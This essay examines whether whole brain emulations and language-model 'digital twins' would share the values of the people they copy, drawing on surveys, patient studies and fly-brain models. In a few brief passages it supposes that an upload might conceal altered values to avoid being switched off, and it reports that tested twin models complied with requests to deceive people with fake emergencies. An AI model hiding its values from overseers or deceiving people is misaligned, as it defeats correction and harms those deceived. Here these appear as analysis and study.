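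Wyeth is confident of *weak upload sufficiency*, the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. He imagines an emulation that has become the most powerful agent in the world, and expects it to protect its original, give her privileges that improve her life, and object to anyone dismantling her for raw materials. If the emulation's own successors harmed her, the emulation would have made a mistake, because it wanted her unharmed.

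*Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment between an original and an emulation is possible. The emulation could even act purely as an agent for what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for itself. In the savings case, such an upload would read the rule as referring to the woman and help her invest the money. Wyeth believes the claim approximately holds for some people but not all, and says no law of nature forces anyone to cooperate with their emulation.

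Wyeth's reasons come mostly from introspection. He cares about future versions of himself roughly equally, whatever they run on, and thinks this would be almost as true after a split. He expects that as an emulation he would feel sentimental about his original, and that as the original he would cheer on the more capable emulation. Both would want to protect his family and friends, reduce the risk of human extinction and find out whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. Both would also want to take part in this work themselves. He calls this last wish "a bit slippery", because it is unclear how far the emulation's participation would satisfy the original.

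He allows for exceptions. If an original forced an emulation to work constantly for no reward, the emulation might plot to take back "their own" life. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and running an emulation ten thousand times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. He also expects that strong sufficiency would usually decay towards weak sufficiency as the two minds had different experiences.

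This is one man's prediction about a situation no one has been in. The weak claim is plausible, but its importance depends on how much the upload would have to give up to act on its concern. An upload with the resources of a planet could keep one human being safe and comfortable with a tiny fraction of them, so a little concern might be enough. It may not be enough if the upload and that person have to share one savings account, since some siblings go to court over a will even though siblings usually care about each other more than a little.

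One reader of Wyeth's essay asked about people who want power for themselves and would not be content for a model or copy to have it. Re-centring fails for these people, and their copies may be the ones that would do the most with power. Another reader doubted that he was aligned even with himself of ten years earlier. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse how their values have changed, and that he still feels protective of his younger self. The reader replied that this endorsement is mostly a tautology, since the person endorsing the change already has the new values. An upload might likewise approve of everything it had become while the original was appalled.

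A third worried about the opposite danger, that people would run private servers full of uploads and do whatever they liked to them unnoticed. The woman's upload would depend on whoever controlled its hardware. If she controlled it, the upload's safety would depend on how much she cared about it, but Wyeth's definitions concern only how much the upload cares about her.

People who discuss this online make very different predictions about how they would treat a copy of themselves. Some expect to value every copy equally, at least at first. Others expect to treat a copy as a close friend in some situations and a competitor in others. At least one person would want the number of copies reduced to one and thinks the copies would agree. Copies of one person would probably share opinions about politics or which work is worth doing, but most disputes between people are over who gets something, and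 shared opinions don't resolve those. Identical twins, the nearest living comparison, tend to be unusually generous to each other but not selfless. An upload would, however, resemble its original more closely than one twin resembles the other.

Generosity between copies might also fade for a psychological reason. If the woman gives up a holiday so that her upload can have a better robot body, her brain learns from the loss but not from the benefit, which only the upload experiences. After enough such favours she may grow less willing to do them, even if she still believes that they are worth it overall. This follows from how learning by reward works, but no one has observed it in copies.

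*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman's argument concerns which copies would do well under later competition, so it doesn't predict how a typical person would treat a first copy. The economist Robin Hanson argues in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that copies could cooperate through property rights and contracts without such devotion. A person could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it.

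The woman could try this with her savings of $80,000. Suppose each additional dollar matters less to her than the one before, so that she values a sum at the square root of its amount in thousands of dollars. If one of the two will take everything and she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either, she can expect ½ × √80, or about 4.5. An even split guarantees her √40, or about 6.3, so she signs an agreement to divide the money. After the scan she finds that she is the original and still has the account. Honouring the agreement would leave her with 6.3, while breaking it would give her √80, or about 8.9. The same preferences that led her to sign now give her a reason to cheat, unless she values keeping her word or a court would enforce the agreement.

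She may not even have had a selfish reason to sign. If she thought the scan would create someone else, she expected to wake as the original, with the whole $80,000. People's views about identity before the scan would therefore affect how their copies fared. It might also be difficult to hold an upload to a contract that its original had signed. Feygin and her co-authors ask whether the upload would be legally responsible for it, and leave the question open.

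### Caring about one's own and caring about others

Even if an upload were perfectly loyal to its original, other people would be safe only if the original had wished them well. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, objects to the assumption that uploads must be aligned with human values because they have human values. Stalin had human values, and an exact upload of him would too. Dearnaley argues that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires, which is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love.

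Wyeth could accept this. He doesn't believe there are "human values" in general, and advocates only aligning one agent with one person. The upload of a tyrant might serve the tyrant perfectly, and the more accurate the copy, the more certain it would be to keep the tyrant's indifference to everyone else.

As evidence, Dearnaley points out that very few autocrats have served their citizens' interests, and that societies of ordinary people have found they need police and locks. He concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, and that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness. Ordinary law keeps such people reasonably civil as long as nobody is much more capable than everyone else. But uploads could run faster than biological people, keep backups, make duplicates and perhaps improve themselves, so he doubts that ordinary law could restrain them. He thinks that uploading people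 without a well-aligned superhuman AI to police them is more dangerous than building AI without uploading anyone. He thinks most uploads would be in danger too, because they aren't aligned with one another either.

Dearnaley rejects the idea that abundance would solve the problem. A simulated world can provide as many palaces as anyone wants without taking anything from anyone, but dictators also want security, the admiration of their near-equals and good things for relatives who are still biological. They also want to make other people do as they say, and a program can't supply the obedience of real people.

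A reader of Wyeth's essay raised much the same worry, giving the example of a charming executive who seemed to place no moral value on others. Wyeth replied that he would upload more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. He argued that if some were vicious, the rest would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. He and Dearnaley therefore disagree mainly about whether one upload could get so far ahead that the others couldn't restrain it. Both positions are speculative. Dearnaley's depends on uploads being able to enhance themselves quickly and by a large factor, which may not be possible when nobody understands their brains well enough to improve them.

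A reader of Dearnaley's essay proposed editing and monitoring an upload until it was safer than the original person. The reader called the idea dystopian but defended it for a desperate emergency. The upload would no longer be an exact copy, because the editing would be meant to change the person's values.

Dearnaley defines a well-aligned agent as one with no self-interested desires at all, a standard he says even extremely good parents don't meet with their own children. A conscientious nurse and a tyrant both count as unaligned on this definition, but most people would much rather live alongside an upload of the nurse. If copying is exact, whoever chooses the first person to upload also chooses the first upload's values.

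### Who would go first

People who have paid to have their brains preserved are obvious candidates for the first uploads. They have already consented, and for many of them no living original would compete with the copy. In 2025, McKenzie and his co-authors invited 46 biostasis practitioners to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. Fourteen respondents (64 percent) expected whole brain emulation to be the first revival method to become available. Asked whether an optimal emulation would be a genuine revival that allowed their experience to continue, 16 (73 percent) at least leaned towards yes and five (23 percent) towards no. The sample is tiny and consists of people who chose to work in the field, so it is weak evidence of what their customers think.

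McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of *cryonicists*, people who favour preserving the dead at very low temperatures, in which about half felt that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. In another survey they cite, 40.1 percent of philosophers said that a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere, would kill the traveller, and 35.2 percent said that the traveller would survive. People who think they would die have little reason to volunteer for a destructive scan. Almost all of the first uploads might therefore believe that people survive uploading, simply because those who disagreed did not volunteer.

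If the scan destroys the brain, people who are about to die anyway have the least to lose. A healthy person has good reason to wait until others have tried it. The rich might go first if uploading costs anything like the early estimates for mapping a human brain, and Feygin and her co-authors worry that it could become an activity for the wealthy. These are guesses from incentives, and we can't infer much about what else a person values from their illness or wealth. Researchers might also go first, since they are at hand and understand the risks. The Fudan simulation is a loose precedent, because its wiring came partly from an MRI scan of one of the team.

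Feygin and colleagues would prevent that by barring everyone involved in the research, and their relatives, because such people might feel pressure to volunteer and the team could not stay objective about a friend or colleague. They borrow the rule from the Human Genome Project, which didn't let its laboratory staff donate DNA. Another model is the selection of early American astronauts, with volunteers training for a long time before the final choice.

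Their ideal candidate is between 21 and 65, in good mental health, long satisfied with life, friendly, charitable and averse to conflict. They describe the candidate's values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten types. They want someone who is less attached to power and tradition and who strongly values achievement, stimulation and self-direction, because earlier research linked these three values to greater well-being. They also want benevolence, or concern for the people one meets often, and universalism, or concern for all people and for nature. They rank skill at finding good problems, and at understanding oneself and others, above the kinds of intelligence they think programmers could add later.

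The selection has three stages:

- An open call, advertised as widely as possible, collects basic facts and a short essay on why the applicant wants to be uploaded.
- Those who remain take tests of personality, values and intelligence, which Feygin and her co-authors would make "a bit long and tedious" to discourage the half-hearted.
- A small group then lives with the research team for as long as the budget allows, so that the researchers can observe how the applicants treat other people and the applicants can change their minds.

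They exclude people with a significant brain injury or dementia, people with any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. They would like to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could contain any upload that behaved badly.

Parts of this profile conflict. In Schwartz's own theory, achievement is close to power and opposed to benevolence and universalism, so few people score high on both sides. Because the tests are tedious, the people who finish them would be those who most want to be uploaded, whatever their reasons. Feygin and her co-authors offer volunteers a form of immortality as the main benefit, yet they also plan lifelong care for donors who survive the scan. Such a donor would have given up all privacy so that someone else could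 live forever. Only a person who re-centres easily would see that as a benefit, and the criteria don't include this trait.

The panel could not observe everything that an exact copy would preserve, however long it watched. A brain contains responses to situations its owner has never faced, such as having a thousand duplicates or thinking faster than any government. An applicant could be kind throughout a year in the shared house without anyone, including the applicant, knowing how their upload would behave with that much power.

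A reader of Wyeth's essay suggested that some people's uploads might never work out what they ought to want, however long they thought, because they would inherit the original's lack of philosophical skill or interest. Wyeth proposed selecting the first few batches for philosophical competence. The reader replied that philosophically competent people tend to be atheists, so the first uploads would be far less religious than humanity, and many people would oppose the plan for that reason.

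### Who approves of uploading

If volunteers largely selected themselves, surveys might indicate who would come forward. Most of the evidence comes from a group led by Michael Laakasuo at the University of Helsinki. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, the group's first paper on the subject, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, covered four studies with 952 participants in total, according to Kaj_Sotala's (2018) summary, *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*. People who valued moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. Older people also condemned it more, which seems at odds with the idea that those nearest to death would volunteer first. People who were more familiar with science fiction or more afraid of death tended to approve of it.

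Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, then tested the fear that uploading would appeal most to callous and selfish people. They recruited 1,007 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants completed questionnaires and judged twelve moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a bystander in front of a trolley to save several others. They then read a story in which a scientist uploads himself by gradual replacement, his body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Nine questions measured how much they approved of what he had done.

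The table gives each trait's correlation with approval, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The figure for mattering, the sense that one's existence is significant, comes from *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same participants. The last column is an illustrative calculation of how far the first volunteers would be from the average on each trait, in standard deviations, if they were the most approving 1 percent of people and the trait and approval both followed a bell curve.

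| Trait | Correlation with approval | Expected difference among the most approving 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (calculating self-interest and manipulation) | 0.18 | +0.5 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | +0.4 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | about 0 |
| Acceptance of harming one person to save more | 0.26 | +0.7 |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | −0.9 |
| Sense that one's life matters | −0.19 | −0.5 |

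A correlation of 0.18 is small. Machiavellianism accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in approval. In the more approving half of the population, about 56 percent would be above the median for the trait, compared with 50 percent by chance. The difference would be larger if developers took only the keenest volunteers, but even then, the volunteers would stand out more for being hard to disgust than for being manipulative.

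The finding on Machiavellianism also needs confirming in a new sample. The researchers had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy. That link was weak and lost its significance when they simplified their statistical model, so they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and found a stronger link. They call the model preregistered in the abstract, but it was exploratory, as they say in the results.

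The 2023 analysis was also exploratory. On a 1-to-7 scale, average approval was 4.58 among people who thought the personality ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. If willingness to volunteer follows the same pattern, religious values would be under-represented among the first uploads even if no panel selected for philosophical skill.

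Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022), in *Human enhancement and personality*, asked people for their assumptions about several ways of enhancing humans, including mind uploading. Participants' basic values were unrelated to those assumptions, but people with more grandiose narcissism had more negative ones. This weakens the idea that selfish people in general are drawn to such technology, though people with negative assumptions about a method might still use it.

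The Helsinki surveys measured whether people thought a fictional scientist had acted rightly. Someone could approve of his choice without wanting to make it, or secretly envy him while condemning it. The researchers also chose a story in which the body dies so that participants wouldn't have to think about two copies of one mind. The results therefore don't show who would volunteer if they had to live alongside their upload and share their savings and marriage with it.

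Who is uploaded first could also affect who is uploaded next. Wyeth hopes to be among the early emulations to shape the culture and rules of the society that follows. He says he would then probably upload many rationalists, members of the online community where he published the essay, in the second batch. The reader who had asked about philosophical competence wondered why the first uploads, once in power, would upload everyone else at all.

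## How large a copying error would change what a person wants?

An exact copy of a person's brain would start with that person's values, but every real copy would contain errors. The location of the errors would matter more than their number. Surgeons have removed half of a child's brain and the parents still recognised the child's personality, while drugs that act on one family of receptors have led people who had never gambled before to lose their savings gambling.

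### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Mineault mentions other missing details that a modeller would need, such as how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes and how readily each cell fires. The table lists the gaps that seem most likely to affect motivation.

| Missing detail | What it does | Why it may affect motives |
|---|---|---|
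| Types and numbers of receptors | Set how strongly a cell responds to a chemical signal | Drugs that act on dopamine receptors can cause compulsive gambling |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Spread through tissue and change how whole circuits respond | Antidepressants change mood by acting on one of them, serotonin |
| Hormones | Reach the brain through the blood | Testosterone and cortisol levels help to predict aggression |
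| Glia | Release and absorb chemical signals, among other jobs | In zebrafish they help to determine when the animal gives up |
| Learning rules | Determine how experience changes synapses | They shape what an upload comes to want, though not what it wants on its first day |

Researchers can't yet fill these gaps by watching a living brain either. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brains use hundreds of modulating chemicals, of which available sensors detect only a small fraction.

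The zebrafish result shows how leaving out glia could alter behaviour. When a larval zebrafish swims and gets nowhere, it first becomes more active and then stops trying. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025) reports that one chemical, noradrenaline, drives both responses. It quickly excites the animal, but also makes glia release a substance that turns into adenosine, which then suppresses swimming. A model that included the neurons but not the glia would reproduce the extra activity without the suppression that follows. Nobody knows whether human persistence depends on glia in the same way. If it does, an upload without them might keep working on a hopeless project that its original would have dropped.

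In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a copy of the brain's wiring alone might have no motivation, in which case it would do nothing on its own. His evidence is that neuromodulators can switch an entire circuit on or off, and in the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Doctors also calm or excite patients with drugs that probably leave the wiring unchanged. He adds that desire seems to involve feeling a certain way, so if feelings require biology, even a chemically accurate emulation might want nothing.

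The part about chemistry is well supported, but it is an objection only to copying the wiring alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues also want molecular data. The part about feelings relies on how desire seems from the inside, and an accurate emulation without feelings could still make the same pattern of choices as the woman.

Hormone levels also rise and fall over a day without changing what most people live for, so the wrong level for an hour might do an upload little harm. A level that was always wrong, or a receptor that always responded too strongly, would be more worrying.

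### How fly models fill the gaps

Since modellers lack most of this information, they guess it, borrow it from other experiments or adjust it until the model works. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the fly's brain the same resting voltage, firing threshold and signal delay. They also assumed that every synapse has the same strength, which was the only number they adjusted. The wiring still mattered. Every simulation of a strong sugar signal activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when the model used the real connection weights, but only 1 in 100 did after the team shuffled them.

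Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Many of the correct predictions were that nothing would happen. In one trial, the team used light to activate 106 types of cell in living flies, and 14 of those types made the flies extend the proboscis. The model had correctly predicted 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted one other. Without that trial, its accuracy was 84 percent.

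Some of the errors came from the missing chemistry. The model predicted that a cell type called Usnea was unnecessary for feeding, yet flies fed less readily when the researchers silenced those cells. Blocking a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides had the same effect, which suggests that Usnea works partly through chemicals the model leaves out. The model also leaves out hunger, which changes how strongly a living fly's sugar-sensing neurons and some of their neighbours respond. The researchers choose how fast the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, so they have to add any effect of hunger on that rate themselves.

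Another approach is to train the missing values. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the wiring from a map and adjusted the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. This works well for vision because researchers know roughly what the circuit is for. But *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) reports that a fixed wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity, and that recordings from a small number of the neurons can narrow them down.

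Training would be riskier in a human emulation, because whoever chose the target would influence the result. If the laboratory adjusted the woman's emulation until it talked calmly and cooperated with the staff, it would favour settings that make the upload cooperative, even if the woman was stubborn. As an extreme case, Mineault describes some amateur fly demonstrations that train such a flexible controller on top of the connectome that the fly's own wiring hardly matters.

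### Drugs, electrodes and damage

Flies can't report what they want, so the best evidence about motives comes from patients. In Parkinson's disease, cells that produce dopamine die. Doctors often prescribe levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop an *impulse-control disorder*, such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour.

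The largest survey of the problem is the DOMINION study, which a drug manufacturer supported. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected 3,090 patients during routine visits to specialist centres in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about these four behaviours. Of the patients taking an agonist, 17 percent had at least one of the disorders, compared with 7 percent of the others, according to MDedge's conference report. Compulsive buying affected 7.2 percent of those taking an agonist and 2.9 percent of the others, and binge eating affected 5.6 percent and 1.7 percent.

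A survey at a single moment can't prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors may give agonists to patients already at greater risk. Later studies make a causal role more likely. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) found that the disorders became more common with higher doses and longer treatment. The disorders remained common in patients who had cut their dose by more than half, but patients who had stopped no longer differed significantly from those who had never taken an agonist. Levodopa use was not significantly associated with them. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* (Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues, 2020) found more of these symptoms in people who took agonists for hormonal diseases, so Parkinson's alone can't explain them.

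The drugs affect some people much more than others. In DOMINION, 83 percent of the patients on agonists had none of the four disorders. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* lists youth, depression, alcohol use, a family history of these disorders and certain personality traits among the risk factors. A receptor error that is harmless in one person's upload might therefore be ruinous in another's.

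It is less clear that these patients' terminal values change. Many compulsive gamblers wish they could stop, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show whether a drug has changed what someone wants or weakened their ability to act on it. The difference might not matter much to a family that had lost its savings. An upload with an oversensitive dopamine receptor would be like a patient on a permanent dose, and its developers could correct the error only if they knew which setting was wrong.

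Deep brain stimulation delivers electrical pulses through thin electrodes in the brain, and doctors can switch it off to see what changes. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and two colleagues described a Dutch man treated with it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but he wanted to listen to nothing else some months after treatment began. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The reversal suggests that the stimulation caused the change, but this is a single case, and it concerns musical taste rather than his deepest commitments. Frederic Gilbert and his co-authors have argued that claims of personality change after stimulation rest on little first-hand evidence.

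Damage to particular brain regions can alter moral judgement while leaving other abilities intact. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, helps people use emotion in decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues compared six people with damage to both sides of this region with 12 healthy people and 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six were more willing to approve of acts such as smothering a crying baby to keep a hidden group from being found. Their answers to less emotional dilemmas were normal. The sample was tiny, and approving of an act in a story is not the same as doing it, but the result suggests that a change in motives can go unnoticed until a particular question reveals it.

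Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes over several years. In 2015, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,397 patients with dementia and related diseases. They found new criminal behaviour, such as theft, in 37 percent of those with the form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behaviour, but in only 8 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. In an earlier study, Bruce Miller and colleagues found that 7 of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia had a dramatic change of self, for instance in their politics, religion or dress.

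These are large injuries, so they say little about small errors. They do show that memory and conduct can come apart, since Alzheimer's disease usually attacks memory first. An upload could pass every test of the woman's past and still lack her conscience. (Whether relatives would regard it as the same person is a separate matter.)

### What values survive

Other evidence suggests that values are hard to dislodge. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation, sometimes for half an hour. Electrodes on the scalp detect no activity, yet most patients wake up with their memories and attachments. Values must therefore depend on something more lasting than the neurons' momentary firing. This supports the case for scanning dead tissue, but the cooled brain also kept its receptors and learned connections, so the operation doesn't show that a copy could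 do without them.

Many people survive a stroke with a weak arm or damaged speech but still love the same people as before. But in pooled studies, about a third of survivors show apathy, so a stroke can leave someone's convictions intact and still reduce their drive to act on them.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In 1997 Eileen Vining and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described 58 such children and marvelled at how well they kept their personality and sense of humour. By volume, this is a far larger loss than the prefrontal damage in Koenigs's patients. But disease had often impaired that hemisphere before surgery, young brains adapt unusually well, and nobody measured the children's values before and after.

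The remaining hemisphere was also made of normal tissue. If a modeller used the wrong equation for a dopamine receptor, every receptor of that type in the emulation would be wrong, with no correct ones to compensate.

Neural circuits can also behave alike even when their parts differ. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that moves part of a crustacean's stomach, varying the properties of its cells and synapses. Only about 450,000 versions, or about 2 percent, produced a normal rhythm, but some of these had very different properties from one another. An emulation may therefore not need to match the original's properties exactly. But the properties of each successful circuit worked in combination, and random errors would usually break such a combination.

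Living neurons also adjust themselves to keep their activity within a normal range. An emulation that included this self-correction might repair many small errors. But the self-correction would regulate only firing, and a brain could presumably fire stably with more than one set of values.

### A small error in one weight

The woman's concern for family and work can be reduced to a single number to show when a small error matters. Suppose she scores each job offer on how good it is for her family and for her work, and combines the scores as

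value = *w* × family + (1 − *w*) × work,

where *w* is the weight she gives to her family. One offer scores 8 for family and 3 for work, and another scores 5 and 6. The values are 3 + 5*w* and 6 − *w*, which are equal when *w* is 0.5.

If her weight is 0.52, the family-friendly offer wins by 5.60 to 5.48. If a copying error gives her upload a weight of 0.48, the other offer wins by 5.52 to 5.40.

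Now suppose that the offers score (9, 4) and (2, 5). At a weight of 0.52 the first wins by 6.60 to 3.44, and at 0.48 it still wins by 6.40 to 3.56. The weight would have to fall below 0.125 to change the result. In general, if one offer is better for her family by *a* points and worse for her work by *b* points, she prefers it whenever

*w* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The error reverses a choice only if this tipping point lies between 0.48 and 0.52. If the tipping points of the trade-offs she faced were spread evenly between 0 and 1, she and her upload would disagree on 4 percent of those trade-offs.

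Those disagreements would concern the closest decisions, where choosing the other option would lose the upload little by her own standards. In the first example it gives up 0.12 points. This is a reason to tolerate small errors. But the upload would always err towards work, and one close decision can determine many later ones. If it took a post abroad, it would have fewer chances to see the daughter for years.

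Her own weight presumably varies too, with her mood and how the week has gone. If it varies between 0.45 and 0.55, the upload's 0.48 is within her normal range. A reasonable standard for a copy might be that its average weight differs from hers by less than hers varies over an ordinary month. No one has measured such a weight in a person precisely enough to apply this standard, and describing real values would take many weights, which might change with the situation.

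### Could a test find the altered motive?

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard way to judge whether an emulation is accurate. The first benchmarks measure how well a model predicts neural activity. The researchers would also test how the model behaves in a body and responds to deliberate disturbances, but they leave the preservation of personality outside their scope.

An examiner could test the woman before the scan and give the upload the same test afterward. Suppose the test has 20 trade-offs with evenly spread tipping points, and the upload's weight is 0.48 instead of her 0.52. The chance that it gives all 20 of her answers is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 percent. If it gave one different answer, that could be ordinary inconsistency, since she might not repeat all 20 answers herself.

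It would be better to ask about close decisions. Suppose both weights vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.03, hers around 0.52 and the upload's around 0.48. Given the two offers in the first example, she would take the family-friendly one about 75 percent of the time and the upload about 25 percent. An examiner could usually tell them apart by giving each of them twenty versions of that choice on different days. But the examiner would have to find her tipping point for every value that might have changed, while she was still alive.

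Direct questions about values would be less useful, because the upload could answer them from memory. It would know that the original person always put her daughter first, and might say so sincerely while acting otherwise. It might also hide a change if it expected the laboratory to switch off a faulty copy.

Some changes would appear too slowly for a short examination to catch. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports that about 45 percent of the 411 patients whom Corvol's group followed developed a disorder within five years. A week-long examination would have missed most of those cases. A faster computer could run an upload through five years in less time, but the upload would still need five years' worth of realistic temptations.

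Other changes would appear only under unusual conditions. Koenigs's patients gave normal answers until the dilemmas became emotional. Crab stomach circuits that behave alike at ordinary temperatures can fail in different ways when experimenters heat them. An upload might be stressed in a comparable way by gaining great power or learning that it has a hundred copies, and the examiner would have no record of how the woman reacted to either.

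Unlike a doctor with a patient, the laboratory could run many versions of the emulation, each with slightly different estimates of everything the scan left uncertain. If they all chose the family-friendly offer, the uncertainty wouldn't matter for that decision, but if half chose the other job, the scan couldn't settle what she would have done. This test would show the effects of known gaps, but not of a chemical that nobody had thought to include. Each version might also be a person with interests of its own.

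### Brain-like AI with nobody's values

Research on emulation could also produce AI that works like a brain but isn't a copy of any person. Salamon said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, that emulations are attractive because "they have our values". If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a team with a four-year lead over its rivals would have four thousand years of working time to make AI safe. But the research needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, and all three would also help people build brain-like AI. Salamon left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more.

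In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that engineers who understood some of the brain's methods might use them in a machine long before they could copy a whole brain. He calls the result *neuromorphic* AI. It might learn the way the cortex does without having any particular person's memories, loyalties or conscience, and its makers might not understand it well enough to give it good goals.

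The order in which researchers expect to make progress supports this concern. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure produces function in small animals, then applying the rules to maps of mammalian brains. Researchers would therefore learn general rules about how neurons compute and learn before they learned the details of any one person's brain. An AI developer could use those rules immediately, but the woman's devotion to her daughter depends on details that only a scan of her own brain could supply.

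There are reasons to doubt that the danger is large. Developers have built powerful language models without working out how the brain computes, so emulation research may now do little to speed up AI. Some people also hope that a brain-like design would make a machine easier to align with human values. The Asimov Press essayist began with a similar hope but is now less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly. Dearnaley's example of Stalin also counts against this hope, since Stalin's brain had the same general design as everyone else's.

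## Would a model trained on a person's records share that person's values?

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but developers already make copies of living people from their records. Most start with a *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and add information about one person. Researchers call the result a *digital twin*. Businesses mainly want twins to survey as imitation customers. Simile, a start-up in this market, raised $100 million in February 2026, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities*. Because the originals are alive and can answer the same questions as their copies, researchers have data on how well the two match, though most of it concerns stated opinions.

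### How developers build a copy

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged. Developers give it the person's records, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of questionnaire answers, and instruct it to answer as that person would. The records go into the model's *context*, the text it processes before it answers. If developers replace them with another person's records, the same model imitates that person instead.

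*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by adjusting its internal numbers. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model on people's private messages. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply the person had actually sent, and training made that reply more likely. The best version could also look up summaries of up to 11 years of messages. The computing cost less than $5.

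*Personality Latents* (2026) describes a method between these two. The language model stays fixed while a program searches for a list of numbers to feed into it that makes it write more like one person. These lists carried over traits from the Myers-Briggs personality test better than written descriptions did. But the lists for different people didn't differ mainly in those traits, so they mostly captured something else about how people write.

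Some people would add brain data to the records. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley imagines a model trained on humans in general and then fine-tuned on one individual, perhaps closely enough to match some patterns of neural firing. Wyeth has a more detailed proposal. Nobody has yet built a copy of a person by either method.

### Passing for the person

Early studies tested whether people could tell a copy from its original. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes one in which researchers trained the language model GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Dennett answered ten questions, the model produced four answers to each, and 425 participants tried to identify his. The 25 experts on his work were right only 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

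Shi and her co-authors had 114 participants hold three-minute chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. Participants judged the best fine-tuned model to be the real person in 44 percent of chats, compared with 71 percent for the real people and 25 percent for the best model that relied on context alone.

Three minutes of chat tests a copy's style and its knowledge of the person's life, but a copy can have both without the person's values. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested complied with requests to deceive people, for example by inventing an emergency to ask for money. If a stranger got the woman's copy to send her daughter such a message, the message might sound exactly like her, even though she would never have agreed to write it.

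### Comparing a copy with the person's own consistency

Surveys come closer to testing values. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours each. They put each transcript in a language model's context and asked the resulting copies 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. The copies chose the same answer as their originals 69 percent of the time.

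That result is hard to interpret without knowing how often people repeat their own answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81 percent of the time. Dividing that result by this rate gives a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85. This is a fairer measure, since even a perfect copy couldn't be expected to match answers that the person herself would change.

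For comparison, copies given only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71. The interviews therefore closed about half of the gap between this demographic guess and the person's own consistency.

Even a normalised accuracy of 1 would not show that a copy was faithful. Suppose the woman's answer to a yes-or-no question about family and work depends on her week, and she says yes nine times out of ten. If she answers twice, the probability that her answers match is

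0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time, independently each time she is asked. Her answers on two occasions would match 82 percent of the time, and a copy that wavered in the same way would also match her 82 percent of the time. A model that always says yes would match her 90 percent of the time. Dividing 90 by 82 gives the model a normalised accuracy of about 1.1. It predicts her better than a faithful copy would because it leaves out her doubts.

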